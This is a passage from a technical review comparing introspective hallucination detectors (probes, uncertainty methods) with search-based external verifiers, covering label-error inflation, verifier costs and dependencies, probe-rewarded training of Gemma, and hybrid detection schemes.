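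A probe that makes the same errors as the labeller can score higher than a perfect detector. Suppose that 20% of the labelled entities are false and a probe reproduces all of Claude's labels, including the wrong ones. Its measured AUC would be 1, but its true AUC would be 0.92. A perfect detector's measured AUC would be only 0.81, because it would disagree with Claude about every true entity that Claude had flagged.

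The errors that Claude missed still matter for training, because the training treats all text outside the labelled entities as free of hallucinations. This can teach the probe to ignore such errors. Obeso and colleagues reduce this effect by giving labelled tokens ten times the weight of the others. The test can't measure how well the probe detects the missed errors, because its labels don't include them.

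### When the detector and grader share errors

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured how much shared errors can inflate a score. They collected answers that three models had written from supplied documents, and had people label every sentence, with up to six labels for each. They also had a language model judge whether each answer agreed with its document, and its judgments matched the human labels on 74.9% of the answers. They then scored the same hallucination detectors against both sets of labels.

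| Detector | Accuracy on human labels | Accuracy on the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's prompt with three worked examples | 73.8% | 93.0% |
| The same prompt, improved by an automatic tool | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| Consistency with three answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.7% | 74.7% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on human labels | 72.7% | 68.5% |

The consistency method was the most accurate of the four detectors on human labels, but on the judge's labels it scored 17 to 18 points below two detectors that are almost the same system as the judge. Their scores each rose by more than 19 points when the judge's labels replaced the human ones, although the detectors had not improved. Such close similarity makes this an extreme case, but a researcher who had only the judge's labels could not tell from the scores that they were inflated.

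Random errors had the opposite effect. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the accuracy of the detector with worked examples fell from 73.8% to 65.6%, close to the 67% expected if the errors were independent.

Training on the judge's labels did less harm than scoring with them. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B was 70.1% accurate on human labels after training on the judge's labels, compared with 72.7% after training on human ones. A model can apparently learn a good deal from a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time, as long as the model is scored against labels from a different source.

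A detector and a grader can share errors even if neither uses the other's output. Many older studies graded answers by counting the words they shared with a reference answer. This measure tends to mark long answers wrong because they contain many words that the reference doesn't. Some introspective methods also give long answers higher suspicion scores. For example, some base the score on the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks with every token.

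Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods on answers from four models to questions from four datasets, and graded the answers in seven ways. Answer length was competitive with the other detectors when answers were graded by word overlap, but came last when language models graded them. The language models' grades also agreed best with human labels on a sample of 450 answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found the same pattern. All its detectors scored much lower when answers were graded by a language model validated against human judgements instead of by word overlap.

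These studies give good reason to grade with language models instead of word overlap. But Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model in both the grader and the detector would probably create new errors that the two share.

Such errors are hard to correct afterwards. If they depend on the detector's scores, correcting them requires knowing which labels are wrong, not merely how many. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), a study of tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend, shows that one can still calculate limits for the true AUC in this situation, but not its exact value.

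### Has the probe learned Claude's errors?

Obscure facts could easily cause Claude and the probe to make the same errors. Claude tends to flag a true detail when it can't find a page about it. The model that wrote the detail probably saw it only rarely in training, so its activations may show uncertainty. A probe that responds to this uncertainty would give the true detail a high score, which would be counted as correct because it matches Claude's label. Training on thousands of similar labels would make the probe more likely to repeat this error.

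Obeso and colleagues' results give some evidence against a serious problem, that their probes had learned quirks peculiar to the original grader, Claude 4 Sonnet. If they had, their scores should have fallen when a different model, Claude Opus 4, relabeled 224 test answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The AUC of one probe rose from 0.910 to 0.923, and that of another from 0.933 to 0.941. The formula predicts such a rise when a more accurate grader replaces a less accurate one. However, both graders came from Anthropic, and if they also shared instructions and sources, they would probably flag many of the same obscure facts.

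The results on MATH are more reassuring because those labels depend on whether the final answer is correct, not on what Claude can find online. A probe that had learned only Claude's habits would do no better than chance there, but the linear probe reached 0.86, so it must have learned something about correctness itself. There could still be a smaller amount of inflation on the long answers. The linear probe led semantic entropy by 0.15 on LongFact and 0.27 on HealthBench, where Claude supplied the labels, compared with 0.14 on TriviaQA and 0.07 on MATH. Inflation could explain part of the difference, but so could the difficulty of applying semantic entropy to long text.

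The probes also transferred well between models. A probe trained on one model's answers usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC on another model's answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect general signs of factuality, but a probe that detected general signs of obscurity would transfer just as well.

Other researchers have since reused the labels. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a probe with several layers on Qwen2.5-7B and reported an AUC of 0.95 on LongFact, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe. If the audit's error rate applied and the errors were independent, even a perfect detector could reach 0.95 only if about 60% of the labelled entities were false. The more complex probe may be better at recognizing hallucinations, or it may be better at predicting what Claude would flag. A score based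 on Claude's labels can't distinguish these. (The paper's table also gives identical figures for AUC and accuracy, so one of the columns may be a mistake.)

Researchers could settle the question by drawing 1,000 labelled entities at random from the test answers and having people with access to good sources check them without seeing Claude's labels or the probe's scores. The checkers would need a "can't tell" option, because forcing them to choose would recreate the problem with obscure facts.

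The most informative comparison would use only the entities that the checkers found to be true. If 800 were true and Claude had wrongly flagged 15.8% of them, there would be about 126 wrongly flagged entities and 674 correctly passed ones. If the probe gave both groups similar scores, Claude's errors would be independent of the probe's scores, and the probe's true AUC would be higher than the measured one. If the probe gave the wrongly flagged entities clearly higher scores, its measured AUC would be inflated. These groups would be large enough to detect a fairly modest difference in scores.

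Running semantic entropy on the same 800 entities would help explain any difference. Semantic entropy isn't trained on Claude's labels, so if it also gave the wrongly flagged entities higher scores, the likely cause would be that obscure facts are hard for both the generating model and the grader. If only the probe gave them higher scores, it probably learned the errors from Claude.

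## What does external checking cost, and what must be kept running?

An external verifier usually depends on several outside services, whereas a probe can run on the same machine as the model it monitors. A change in any of those services can alter the verifier's verdicts or stop it working.

| What the verifier needs | What can go wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claim extractor | The provider updates the model | The same text yields different claims and a different score |
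| Search service or fixed collection | Rankings change, or the collection goes out of date | The verifier reads different evidence or misses recent facts |
| Page fetching and parsing | A site blocks the request, or a PDF won't open | True claims can look unsupported |
| Support model | The provider retires that version | Verdicts change even if the evidence doesn't |
| Storage | Nobody saved the queries and pages | Nobody can tell why a verdict changed |
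| Permission to send text to other companies | The text is confidential | The verifier can't run, or private text leaves the organisation |

Some requests fail. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a model with web search to check 84,256 generated answers, and lost 9% of them to failed requests. Services also limit how many requests a customer can send per minute. A verifier has to recognize these failures and try again, because if it treats a failed search as one that found no results, it may flag true claims.

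Websites increasingly try to block automated visitors. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that CAPTCHAs and similar measures already interfere with automated tests on live pages, and predicts that they will become more restrictive. Even when a page opens, the verifier may not read all of it. The search system in *VistaHop* (2026) cuts each page off at 30,000 characters, which could leave out evidence that appears late in a long report.

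The search service may also face legal trouble. VeriScore gets its Google results through a company called Serper. In December 2025, Google announced a lawsuit against SerpApi, another company that supplies Google results (DeLaine Prado, 2025, *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*). A judge later dismissed the case but let Google refile some of its claims (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed*). If Google eventually won such a case, verifiers that rely on these companies could lose access to the search results they use as evidence.

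### The same search on another day

Live search results vary even over a few minutes. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a test that sent 100 queries to Google twice in quick succession. On average, 7.67 of the top ten results appeared both times, and only 5.64 were in the same position. The lists differed more after a week. *PASS-FC* (2025) cites 2023 work by Chen and others in which only 30% of the web addresses matched after two months, although the verdicts stayed largely the same. A well-documented claim can probably still be checked if a few pages are lost, but checking an obscure one may depend on a single page.

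Search engines that write an answer seem even less stable. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) sent them the same prompt several times on the same day and measured how much their sources overlapped between runs (shared sources divided by all distinct sources). The overlap averaged between 0.32 and 0.43, compared with about 0.62 for the two Google lists. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), one such engine, GPT-Search, changed its overall answer between yes, no and mixed across repeated runs for 15–22% of queries. Graders that search the web through a model's built-in tool could have similar problems.

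Verdicts can still vary when the evidence is held fixed. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports that identical requests to the same model sometimes produced different verdicts. The variation shrank when a single loaded copy of the model handled every request.

Researchers can't ask a search company to restore last month's rankings. The search service Serper doesn't identify the version of its ranking model, and *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) notes that another service, Tavily, doesn't disclose its index or ranking model. The paper recommends testing all the systems in a comparison within a short period and publishing the raw search results. *VistaHop* records each result's provider, query, rank, URL, title, snippet and time.

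Saving the text of the pages also helps, because cited pages may later change, redirect, disappear or become blocked, as *LongSearchEval* (2026) warns. *UniACE* (2026) replaces the live web with a fixed collection. Some tasks in BrowseComp, an older test of web browsing, had become unsolvable because their pages had expired, so the researchers had two AI agents look for replacements.

### A grader that no longer exists

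Prasad and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for checking. On 18 September 2026, Google (2026) told users that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". Six weeks later it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Google has sent all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December.

Anyone who reruns the study's code may therefore get labels from a different model without noticing. The new model also lacks the old randomness settings, which Prasad and colleagues had kept low to make the labels more consistent. Researchers can avoid this by using a grader whose weights they can download and keep.

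### Private text

A verifier may send a text to one company to extract the claims, a second to search for evidence and a third to judge the claims. VeriFastScore, the one-pass system by Rajendhran and colleagues, sends whole sentences to Serper as search queries. Rewriting claims to stand alone can expose even more information. For example, "She was admitted on Tuesday" would be rewritten to include the patient's name.

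An organisation can keep its text private by running the models and a document collection on its own machines, but someone has to keep the collection up to date. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), finding evidence for 27,751 claims from medical answers took between 5 and 27 hours, depending on the retrieval method, and judging them with the open model Qwen3.6-27B took 147 hours. Judging the claims with GPT-5.4 cost $149.82, or about half a cent each, but required sending them to OpenAI.

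### Checking a response with 60 claims

Rajendhran and colleagues timed VeriScore on 200 responses, which averaged 14 sentences and 23 claims. The searches took 21.4 seconds per response, or 0.93 seconds each. The 37 model calls per response took 83.0 seconds, or 2.24 seconds each.

Suppose a verifier works at the same speed on a response with 60 claims, or about 37 sentences at the same density of claims. It makes one call per sentence to extract the claims. For each claim, it searches three times, writing a new query before each search, and then gives a verdict.

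| Step | Number | Seconds each | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 37 | 2.24 | 83 |
| Writing queries | 180 | 2.24 | 403 |
| Searching | 180 | 0.93 | 167 |
| Judging claims | 60 | 2.24 | 134 |
| Total | 457 | | 787 |

Done one after another, these steps take about 13 minutes. With five searches per claim, as in SAFE, they would take more than 19.

Most of the work can run in parallel, since the verdict on one claim doesn't depend on the others. But each claim needs an extraction, three rounds of querying and searching, and a verdict, in that order. These steps take 14 seconds even if the verifier handles all 60 claims at once, and sending so many requests together could exceed a service's rate limit.

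The price depends mostly on which system runs the searches. At Serper's rate of $0.75 per thousand queries, the 180 searches would cost about 14 cents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's web search cost $35 per thousand requests, so checking 60 claims with one request each would cost $2.10, plus the cost of the model. At $1.16 per claim, DeepFact-Eval would cost about $70 for the same 60 claims.

### Why a verifier can't check each word as it appears

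In Rajendhran and colleagues' data, a response with 60 claims would be about 1,100 tokens. A model that writes 50 tokens per second, a plausible speed for a chatbot, would finish it in 22 seconds, but would need almost an hour if it had to wait for one search and one verdict after every token.

Most of those checks would also be pointless, because an unfinished sentence such as "*Wonderwall Music* came out in" has no date to check yet. A verifier could instead check each sentence in the background while the model keeps writing, but at 14 seconds per check, the model would have written another 700 tokens before the result arrived. By then the user may have read a false claim, and the model may have relied on it in later sentences.

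An external verifier can check a finished draft before anyone sees it, but the user has to wait. A probe can score a claim almost as soon as the model writes it, because it uses activations the model has already computed.

### Replacing the grader with probes

Training a model can require millions of verdicts. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used an external verifier to label a large set of examples. They then trained probes to predict those labels and used the probes as the reward when training Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning.

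1. Gemma answered about 21,000 questions from a dataset by Obeso and colleagues, four times each.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 65 claims from each answer and checked them with web search, in batches of ten. It checked every claim twice, and claims with conflicting labels became "insufficient information". Of about 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% unsupported and 12% insufficient.
3. Gemma tried to correct or retract the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded about 660,000 of these attempts.
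4. The researchers trained four probes. One finds claims in the text, one estimates whether a claim is false, and the other two predict Gemini's grades for corrections and retractions.
5. During reinforcement learning, Gemma wrote new answers. For each claim the probes flagged, the researchers sampled 32 attempts to fix it, and the training rewarded attempts that the probes scored highly. Gemma also judged whether the attempts were readable and specific.

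The reward probes read the activations of an unchanged copy of the original Gemma, so the model being trained could not raise its reward just by changing its own activations.

Each training step needed 32,768 rewards, or about 9.8 million over 300 steps. At $35 per thousand, Gemini's search fees alone would have been $344,064. The probes ran for 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs at $2.40 an hour each, which cost about $3,818, roughly a ninetieth of Gemini's estimated search fees.

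The $3,818 doesn't include the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten takes about a million requests, and grading the attempts took another 660,000. At the same price, the search fees for all these requests would be about $58,000. With those fees included, the probes cost a little under a fifth as much as Gemini would have. Their cost advantage would grow with further training runs, which could reuse the same labels.

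### Where the 58% reduction came from

Prasad and colleagues report that hallucinations fell by 58%, but that figure is for the whole system, not the trained model alone. The probes monitor the answer as Gemma writes it. When they flag a claim, Gemma writes 32 possible fixes, each either a correction or a retraction. The system chooses the more common type and inserts the fix of that type that the probes score highest. Gemma then continues the answer.

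| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained Gemma, writing on after inserted fixes | 9.6 | 35% |
| After subtracting the hallucinations that the fixes resolved | 7.4 | 13% |

The largest part of the reduction came from Gemma making fewer false claims after seeing its own fixes. Much of this didn't require reinforcement learning, since the original Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitor and one attempt at each fix.

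The live monitor had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so it missed 44% of the hallucinations. Of those it caught, Gemma corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. The system corrected only about 12% of all hallucinations. A retraction may be only a statement that the model isn't familiar with a paper it has cited.

The monitor also wrongly flagged about 0.9 claims per answer. The original Gemma kept roughly 30–40% of these claims, but the trained model almost never did, probably because the training gave no reward for keeping a claim. The 58% figure counts these unnecessary changes as new errors. In about 3% of answers, the fixes disrupted the text. In one, Gemma discussed the real court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, then wrote that it had never heard of the case and kept retracting what it had written.

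Gemini 2.5 Pro both produced the labels for the probes and scored the final result, using the same prompts and search tool. Errors it makes in both roles could inflate the result, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because the system gets credit for withdrawing true details that Gemini wrongly flags. Nobody has measured how large this effect is here. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. The 58% figure would be more convincing if people, or a grader from another company, had scored the answers.

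### Checking everything in one pass

VeriFastScore searches once per sentence instead of once per claim, and replaces VeriScore's separate model calls with a single call to an 8-billion-parameter model.

| | Searching | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 21.4 s | 83.0 s | 104.4 s |
| VeriFastScore | 13.5 s | 9.5 s | 23.0 s |

Rajendhran and colleagues report a 6.6-fold speed-up, but these average times give 4.5. They may have averaged the speed-ups for individual responses. Search costs fell by 39%.

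VeriFastScore reproduced both the claim and the verdict for 66% of VeriScore's claims. It gave a different verdict for 18% and missed 15%. The two systems' scores correlated at 0.80 for individual responses and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 language models, so VeriFastScore is better suited to ranking models than to finding the errors in a particular text.

In a manual check of 21 responses, the verifier left out claims in 29% of them, and in half of those it covered only the last few sentences. About 8.5% of its verdicts were wrong, mostly because it accepted unsupported claims. Rajendhran and colleagues consider it still too slow to provide rewards during training.

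### Fewer searches

Searching only once per claim also saves money. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* used 293 claims to compare a single search with systems that decide whether to search again. In small collections built around the known evidence, one search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The systems that could search again made two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent improvement.

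The accuracy of the single search fell by 17 to 29 points when it was run against full collections, and searching again didn't recover the loss. The study used only one 9-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might produce better follow-up searches. Even so, it makes sense to test whether repeated searches help before paying for them.

Related claims can also share a search. *EAVer* (2026) groups claims by the person or thing they are about, so one search on *Wonderwall Music* could cover both the claim that it was Harrison's first solo album and the claim about its release date. But a general search might confirm the first claim and miss the month of release.

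Sharing searches would also have made Gemini a much cheaper source of rewards in the Goodfire study. All 32 attempts to fix a claim concern the same error, so one search per claim instead of one per attempt would cut the estimated search fees from $344,064 to $10,752. Gemini would still have to read every attempt, and a correction that introduced a new fact would need its own search.

A system may also make fewer calls because it checks fewer claims. Wang and colleagues ran three systems with GPT-5.1. VeriScore made 71 calls per response and checked 53 claims. FastFact made 37 calls per response but checked only 6 claims, so it made more than four times as many calls per claim as VeriScore.

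Caching, or saving and reusing search results, makes repeated claims almost free to check and the results easier to reproduce. However, saved pages go out of date, and a bad result keeps causing the same error until someone replaces it. A page with an album's release date can stay in the cache for years, but one with a share price may be useless within minutes.

### Searching only for doubtful claims

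The most selective systems pay for further checking only when a cheaper method gives an uncertain result. *EAVer* has a model rate its confidence in each claim, and searches only for groups of claims that include at least one rated low. As with FIRE, a false claim can pass without a search if the model is confident in it.

The checker in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) retrieves evidence for every claim, so it doesn't rely on a model's memory. To reduce the cost of judging, a small entailment classifier accepts a claim when it is more than 99% confident that the evidence supports it, and a more expensive language model judges the rest. If the classifier confidently accepts a claim that the evidence doesn't support, no later step corrects the error.

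A probe could also choose which claims to search for, and Prasad and colleagues suggest calling a more expensive verifier when their probes are unsure. In their results with fixes inserted, the monitor flagged about 6 of the 59 claims in an average answer. Searching for only those would cut searches by almost 90% and probably catch most of the monitor's false alarms. But it would leave unchecked the 44% of hallucinations that the monitor missed. Lowering the monitor's threshold would catch more of them but require more searches.

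## Why are external verifiers the baseline for introspective methods, and which does better?

External verifiers are the baseline mainly because they can catch errors that a model states with complete confidence, which introspective methods tend to miss. An introspective method has to be nearly as accurate as an external verifier, or make up for its misses by being cheaper, faster or able to check claims that a search can't.

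*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) argues that uncertainty often reveals errors caused by missing knowledge, poor reasoning or too much randomness in choosing words, but usually not errors caused by false knowledge. It therefore recommends combining its uncertainty method with retrieval.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) measured how often detectors miss such errors. They asked two small models trivia questions, then repeated each question with other wordings, instructions and randomness settings. If any variation produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If every answer was wrong and none expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. The table shows how seven uncertainty-based detectors performed when some instructions invited the model to answer "I don't know".

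| Kind of wrong answer | Share of wrong answers | Missed by the detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 4% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 64% | 35.9% |
| Always wrong, but sometimes expressed doubt | 32% | 30.8% |

Without that invitation, confabulations made up 36% of the wrong answers, and the detectors missed about a third of them. Once the model had the option, most confabulations became admissions of doubt, and the few that remained were the hardest to detect. These account for about 2 missed errors per 100 wrong answers, compared with about 23 for semantic illusions. Most of the missed errors were on questions that the model could answer correctly if they were worded differently, so asking again might catch some of them without a search. The detectors' miss rates for confabulations also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points.

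Methods that drew on outside knowledge detected all three kinds of error at similar rates, which is desirable in a baseline, but they can be expensive. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), language models wrote misinformation articles and a search agent checked them. An article from the cheapest models cost about 0.1 cents to write and over 20 cents to check. Web searches made up roughly two thirds of the average checking cost.

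### What a fair test needs

For a fair comparison, both methods have to judge the same outputs. Most introspective methods need signals from the model that wrote the text, so they don't work on human-written claims such as those in FEVER.

When a probe is compared with an external verifier, the labels should come from neither of them. If a model with web search supplies the labels, as in Obeso and colleagues' study, the test can't be used to tell whether the probe beats that model, because every disagreement is scored as the probe's error.

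The external verifier and the introspective method also need similar amounts of tuning. A researcher who tries a dozen versions of one and two of the other will probably get a better score for the first by luck. Training on questions like those in the test also gives an advantage, so either both methods should have it or neither should.

The retriever has to be strong. Otherwise, the result mostly reflects a poor search, which more searches may not fix. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, a single search missed some or all of the evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims, even though that evidence was in the collection. Follow-up searches completed the evidence for at most three claims per dataset. Rerunning the single search changed its accuracy by two to five points, about as much as the best repeated-search system's lead, so a fair test should run each system more than once.

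Finally, the test should report costs and abstentions. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), when Jev, a small support model, judged every claim, 84.1% of its "supported" verdicts were right, and it accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims. When it answered only the 35.2% of claims it was most confident about, the figures were 97.1% and 2.1%. An equally good rival that had to judge every claim would look much worse than Jev did when it could abstain.

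### UniFact: 13 introspective methods against four verifiers

Su and colleagues built a framework called UniFact to compare the two kinds of method on the same outputs. It works as follows:

1. A model answers 500 questions from each of six sets, in at most 30 tokens per answer. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.
2. The framework saves the model's probabilities and activations, and takes five more samples for the methods that need them.
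3. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, labels each answer by comparing it with the reference answer and evidence.
4. Thirteen introspective methods judge the answer from the saved signals and samples. Four external verifiers judge it from Wikipedia passages that they have to find themselves.

Two of the four verifiers prompt Qwen-2.5-32B to rate the answer. The other two use BERT, a small, older language model, which Su and colleagues trained to classify answers. One verifier of each type searches with the question alone, and the other adds the answer to the query. The table gives the highest AUC for each kind of method.

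| Questions | Llama, introspective | Llama, retrieval | Qwen, introspective | Qwen, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA, bridge | **0.70** | 0.65 | **0.72** | 0.59 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, comparison | 0.76 | **0.78** | **0.74** | 0.64 |
| HotpotQA, comparison | **0.75** | 0.74 | 0.73 | **0.77** |
| Natural Questions | **0.76** | 0.75 | 0.70 | **0.75** |
| PopQA | 0.80 | **0.83** | **0.81** | 0.76 |
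| TriviaQA | **0.77** | 0.74 | 0.74 | **0.81** |

Introspective methods lead on four of the six sets for Llama and three for Qwen. Su and colleagues fairly conclude that neither approach is better everywhere. Seven wins out of twelve are not enough to show that introspection is even slightly better overall.

The table compares the best of 13 introspective methods with the best of four external ones. If all 17 were equally good, an introspective method would win by chance 13 times out of 17, or about nine times out of twelve, but introspective methods won only seven. Four of the six gaps for Llama are also about 0.02 or smaller, which is roughly the standard error of an AUC near 0.75 with 500 questions.

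Six different introspective methods share the seven wins and the five second places. A user would have to choose one before seeing the labels, so averages over the six sets are more informative. For Llama, the best introspective method averages 0.715 and the best verifier 0.721. For Qwen, the averages are 0.674 and 0.685. The verifiers are slightly ahead on both models, but these are practically ties.

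PTrue, which estimates the probability that the model's own answer is true, was the best introspective method for Qwen, but it averaged 0.45 on Llama's answers, worse than guessing. Su and colleagues' results don't clearly show that verifiers are more stable across models, though they take such swings as a sign of it. The best verifier for Llama lost about six points when it checked Qwen's answers instead, and so did the best introspective method for Llama, which averages the model's uncertainty about each token.

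### Were both sides at their best?

The verifiers had a weak search tool, which matched keywords in Wikipedia and returned three passages of about 100 words each. This is especially limiting for questions that combine facts from several articles. On the bridge questions with Qwen, three of the four verifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

The study used Qwen-2.5-32B in two roles, and the difference in its scores shows how much the evidence matters. As the judge, given the reference answer and evidence, it had an AUC of 0.98 on the answers that people reviewed. As a verifier that had to find passages using the question and answer, it averaged 0.62 on Llama's answers and 0.68 on Qwen's. Better retrieval wouldn't close the whole gap, because having the reference answer makes the job much easier. But it could probably close a good part of it, since the two retrieval failures that Su and colleagues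 describe both disappeared once the search found the right passage.

Using one model both to label and to verify the answers is not ideal, but the human review suggests that few labels were wrong, so any shared errors should have little effect. The BERT verifiers had a clearer advantage because they were trained on answers that the same framework had generated and labelled, though for different questions from those in the test, whereas the introspective methods used the settings from their original papers.

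Some introspective methods may also have done worse here than they could. Semantic entropy had an AUC of only 0.53 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.81 on the same dataset with a much larger Llama model in Obeso and colleagues' study. The models and answer formats differ, but the gap is large for a standard method.

The introspective check also has a weakness that more tuning might not fix. Asked who directed the 1939 western *Stagecoach*, a model correctly answered John Ford and added that the film is considered one of the greatest westerns ever made. The check flagged the answer. Su and colleagues attribute this to the many ways of phrasing such a sentence, which can leave a model uncertain of the next word even when it is certain of the director. Short answers such as "There are 50 states in the United States" didn't cause this problem.

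### Do they make different mistakes?

If the two kinds of method fail on different answers, combining them could beat either one. Su and colleagues measured this for every pair of methods in three ways:

- The disagreement rate is the share of answers that exactly one of the two methods judges correctly.
- The ideal gain is how much accuracy would rise above that of the better method if someone always knew which of the two to trust.
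- The correction rate is how often one method is right when the other is wrong, averaged over both directions.

| Pair | Disagreement rate | Ideal gain | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two introspective methods | 0.315 | 0.118 | 0.503 |
| Two retrieval methods | 0.379 | 0.102 | 0.496 |
| One of each | 0.428 | 0.144 | 0.634 |

To illustrate the last row with invented numbers, suppose two methods judge the same 1,000 answers. The stronger method judges 740 correctly and the weaker 600.

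| | Weaker method right | Weaker method wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger method right | 456 | 284 |
| Stronger method wrong | 144 | 116 |

The two methods disagree on 428 answers. Someone who always knew which method to trust would be right about 884 answers, 144 more than the stronger method alone. The stronger method is right on 71% of the answers the weaker one gets wrong (284 of 400), and the weaker method is right on 55% of the answers the stronger one gets wrong (144 of 260). Averaging these two percentages gives a correction rate of 0.63.

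Mixed pairs score highest on all three measures, which Su and colleagues take as evidence that the two approaches complement each other. But a method paired with a coin toss can score almost as well, even though the coin can't help correct the method's mistakes. If the stronger method, which is right 74% of the time, were paired with a coin toss, the two would disagree on half of the answers, the ideal gain would be 0.13, and the correction rate would be 0.62. Several of the methods in the study were close to coin tosses on some question sets, so these measures are weak evidence that methods complement each other unless actually combining them improves the results.

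### Two ways to combine them

Su and colleagues tried two designs. The simpler one averages the suspicion scores from an introspective method and a verifier:

*S*(hybrid) = ½ × *S*(introspective) + ½ × *S*(verifier)

If a verifier gives an answer a score of 0.9 because it found no evidence, and the model's low uncertainty gives the same answer a score of 0.2, the hybrid score is their average, 0.55. The two scores have equal weight to avoid tuning the formula for each dataset.

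In the other design, the verifier searches first and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough information". The system accepts either of the first two verdicts and falls back on the introspective score only when the verdict is "not enough information".

The table gives averages over the six question sets. "Token uncertainty" is the method that averages the model's uncertainty about each token.

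| Method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Best single introspective method | 0.715 | 0.674 |
| Best single verifier | 0.721 | 0.685 |
| Average of BERT (question only) and token uncertainty | 0.769 | 0.702 |
| Average of Qwen-2.5-32B (question and answer) and token uncertainty | 0.705 | 0.727 |
| Fallback from Qwen-2.5-32B to token uncertainty | 0.790 | 0.725 |

The fallback beat the best single method by about seven points for Llama and four for Qwen. This is better evidence that the methods complement each other than the disagreement rates are, because the fallback worked without anyone knowing in advance which method to trust.

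However, part of the gain may not come from introspection. On Llama's answers to PopQA, the verifier alone had an AUC of 0.49 and token uncertainty 0.59, yet the fallback built from them reached 0.81. Two signals that weak could hardly combine to give such a result, so the verifier's different task in each setup probably explains it. On its own, the verifier had to rate every answer from 0 to 1 and was prompted to treat information missing from the passages as hallucinated. In the fallback, it could return a verdict of not enough information. Letting it abstain may have helped as much as the introspective score did, but Su and colleagues don't report results for the three-way verdicts alone.

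Su and colleagues describe the hybrids as consistently the best, which is true on all six sets with Llama but only four with Qwen. On the other two, PTrue beat the best hybrid on the 2WikiMultihopQA comparison questions (0.745 to 0.729), and an introspective method called EUBHD beat it on PopQA (0.813 to 0.810). Both gaps are small, and the comparison favors PTrue and EUBHD because each was picked as the best of 13 methods. The bigger concern for users is that a particular hybrid can fail badly. The fallback scored 0.50 on the bridge questions with Qwen, while MIND, which reads activations, scored 0.72.

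Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani (2025), in *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, combined the approaches differently by giving a model text from the top Google result before it wrote the samples for SelfCheckGPT, a sampling consistency method. They also gave the text to a model that judged answers directly. Search raised accuracy in 13 of 18 comparisons, lowered it in three and made no difference in two. The average gain was just under three points, but each dataset had only 100 answers.

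The best version of SelfCheckGPT averaged 66% accuracy without search, compared with 62% for the best direct judge with search. This doesn't quite show that introspection does better, because no model was checking its own work. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the samples, while ChatGPT and other models wrote the answers being tested, so the comparison tested agreement between different models.

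Su and colleagues' fallback searches for every answer, so it can improve accuracy but doesn't save any searches. Systems designed to save money search last. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) splits scientific claims into facts of up to 25 words and checks each against the supplied evidence with a small support model. It searches the web only when that model is uncertain, and then only within a restricted set of sources.

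*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses two signals to decide how to search: the probability a model gives to its verdict, and whether its reasoning stays stable when a prompt pushes it to argue the opposite. If the probability is low and the reasoning is unstable, the system searches deeply. If the probability is high but the reasoning is unstable, the system searches for the points on which the reasoning changed. If the reasoning is stable but the probability is low, the model identifies what information it lacks, then writes a query for it.

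Both systems measure the uncertainty of the model that checks the claim, which may not be the model that wrote it. Like FIRE, they can accept a false claim if the checking model is confident in it. The fallback avoids this problem whenever its search finds evidence.

### INTRA: checking a claim from activations alone

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can check an isolated claim using only the knowledge stored in its parameters. The model receives a statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", without the question or the surrounding text, and a method turns its response into a probability that the claim is true.

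Their own method, INTRA, reads the activations in three steps:

1. In each layer, it combines the activations of all the claim's tokens into a weighted average, **h**. It learns which tokens deserve the most weight.
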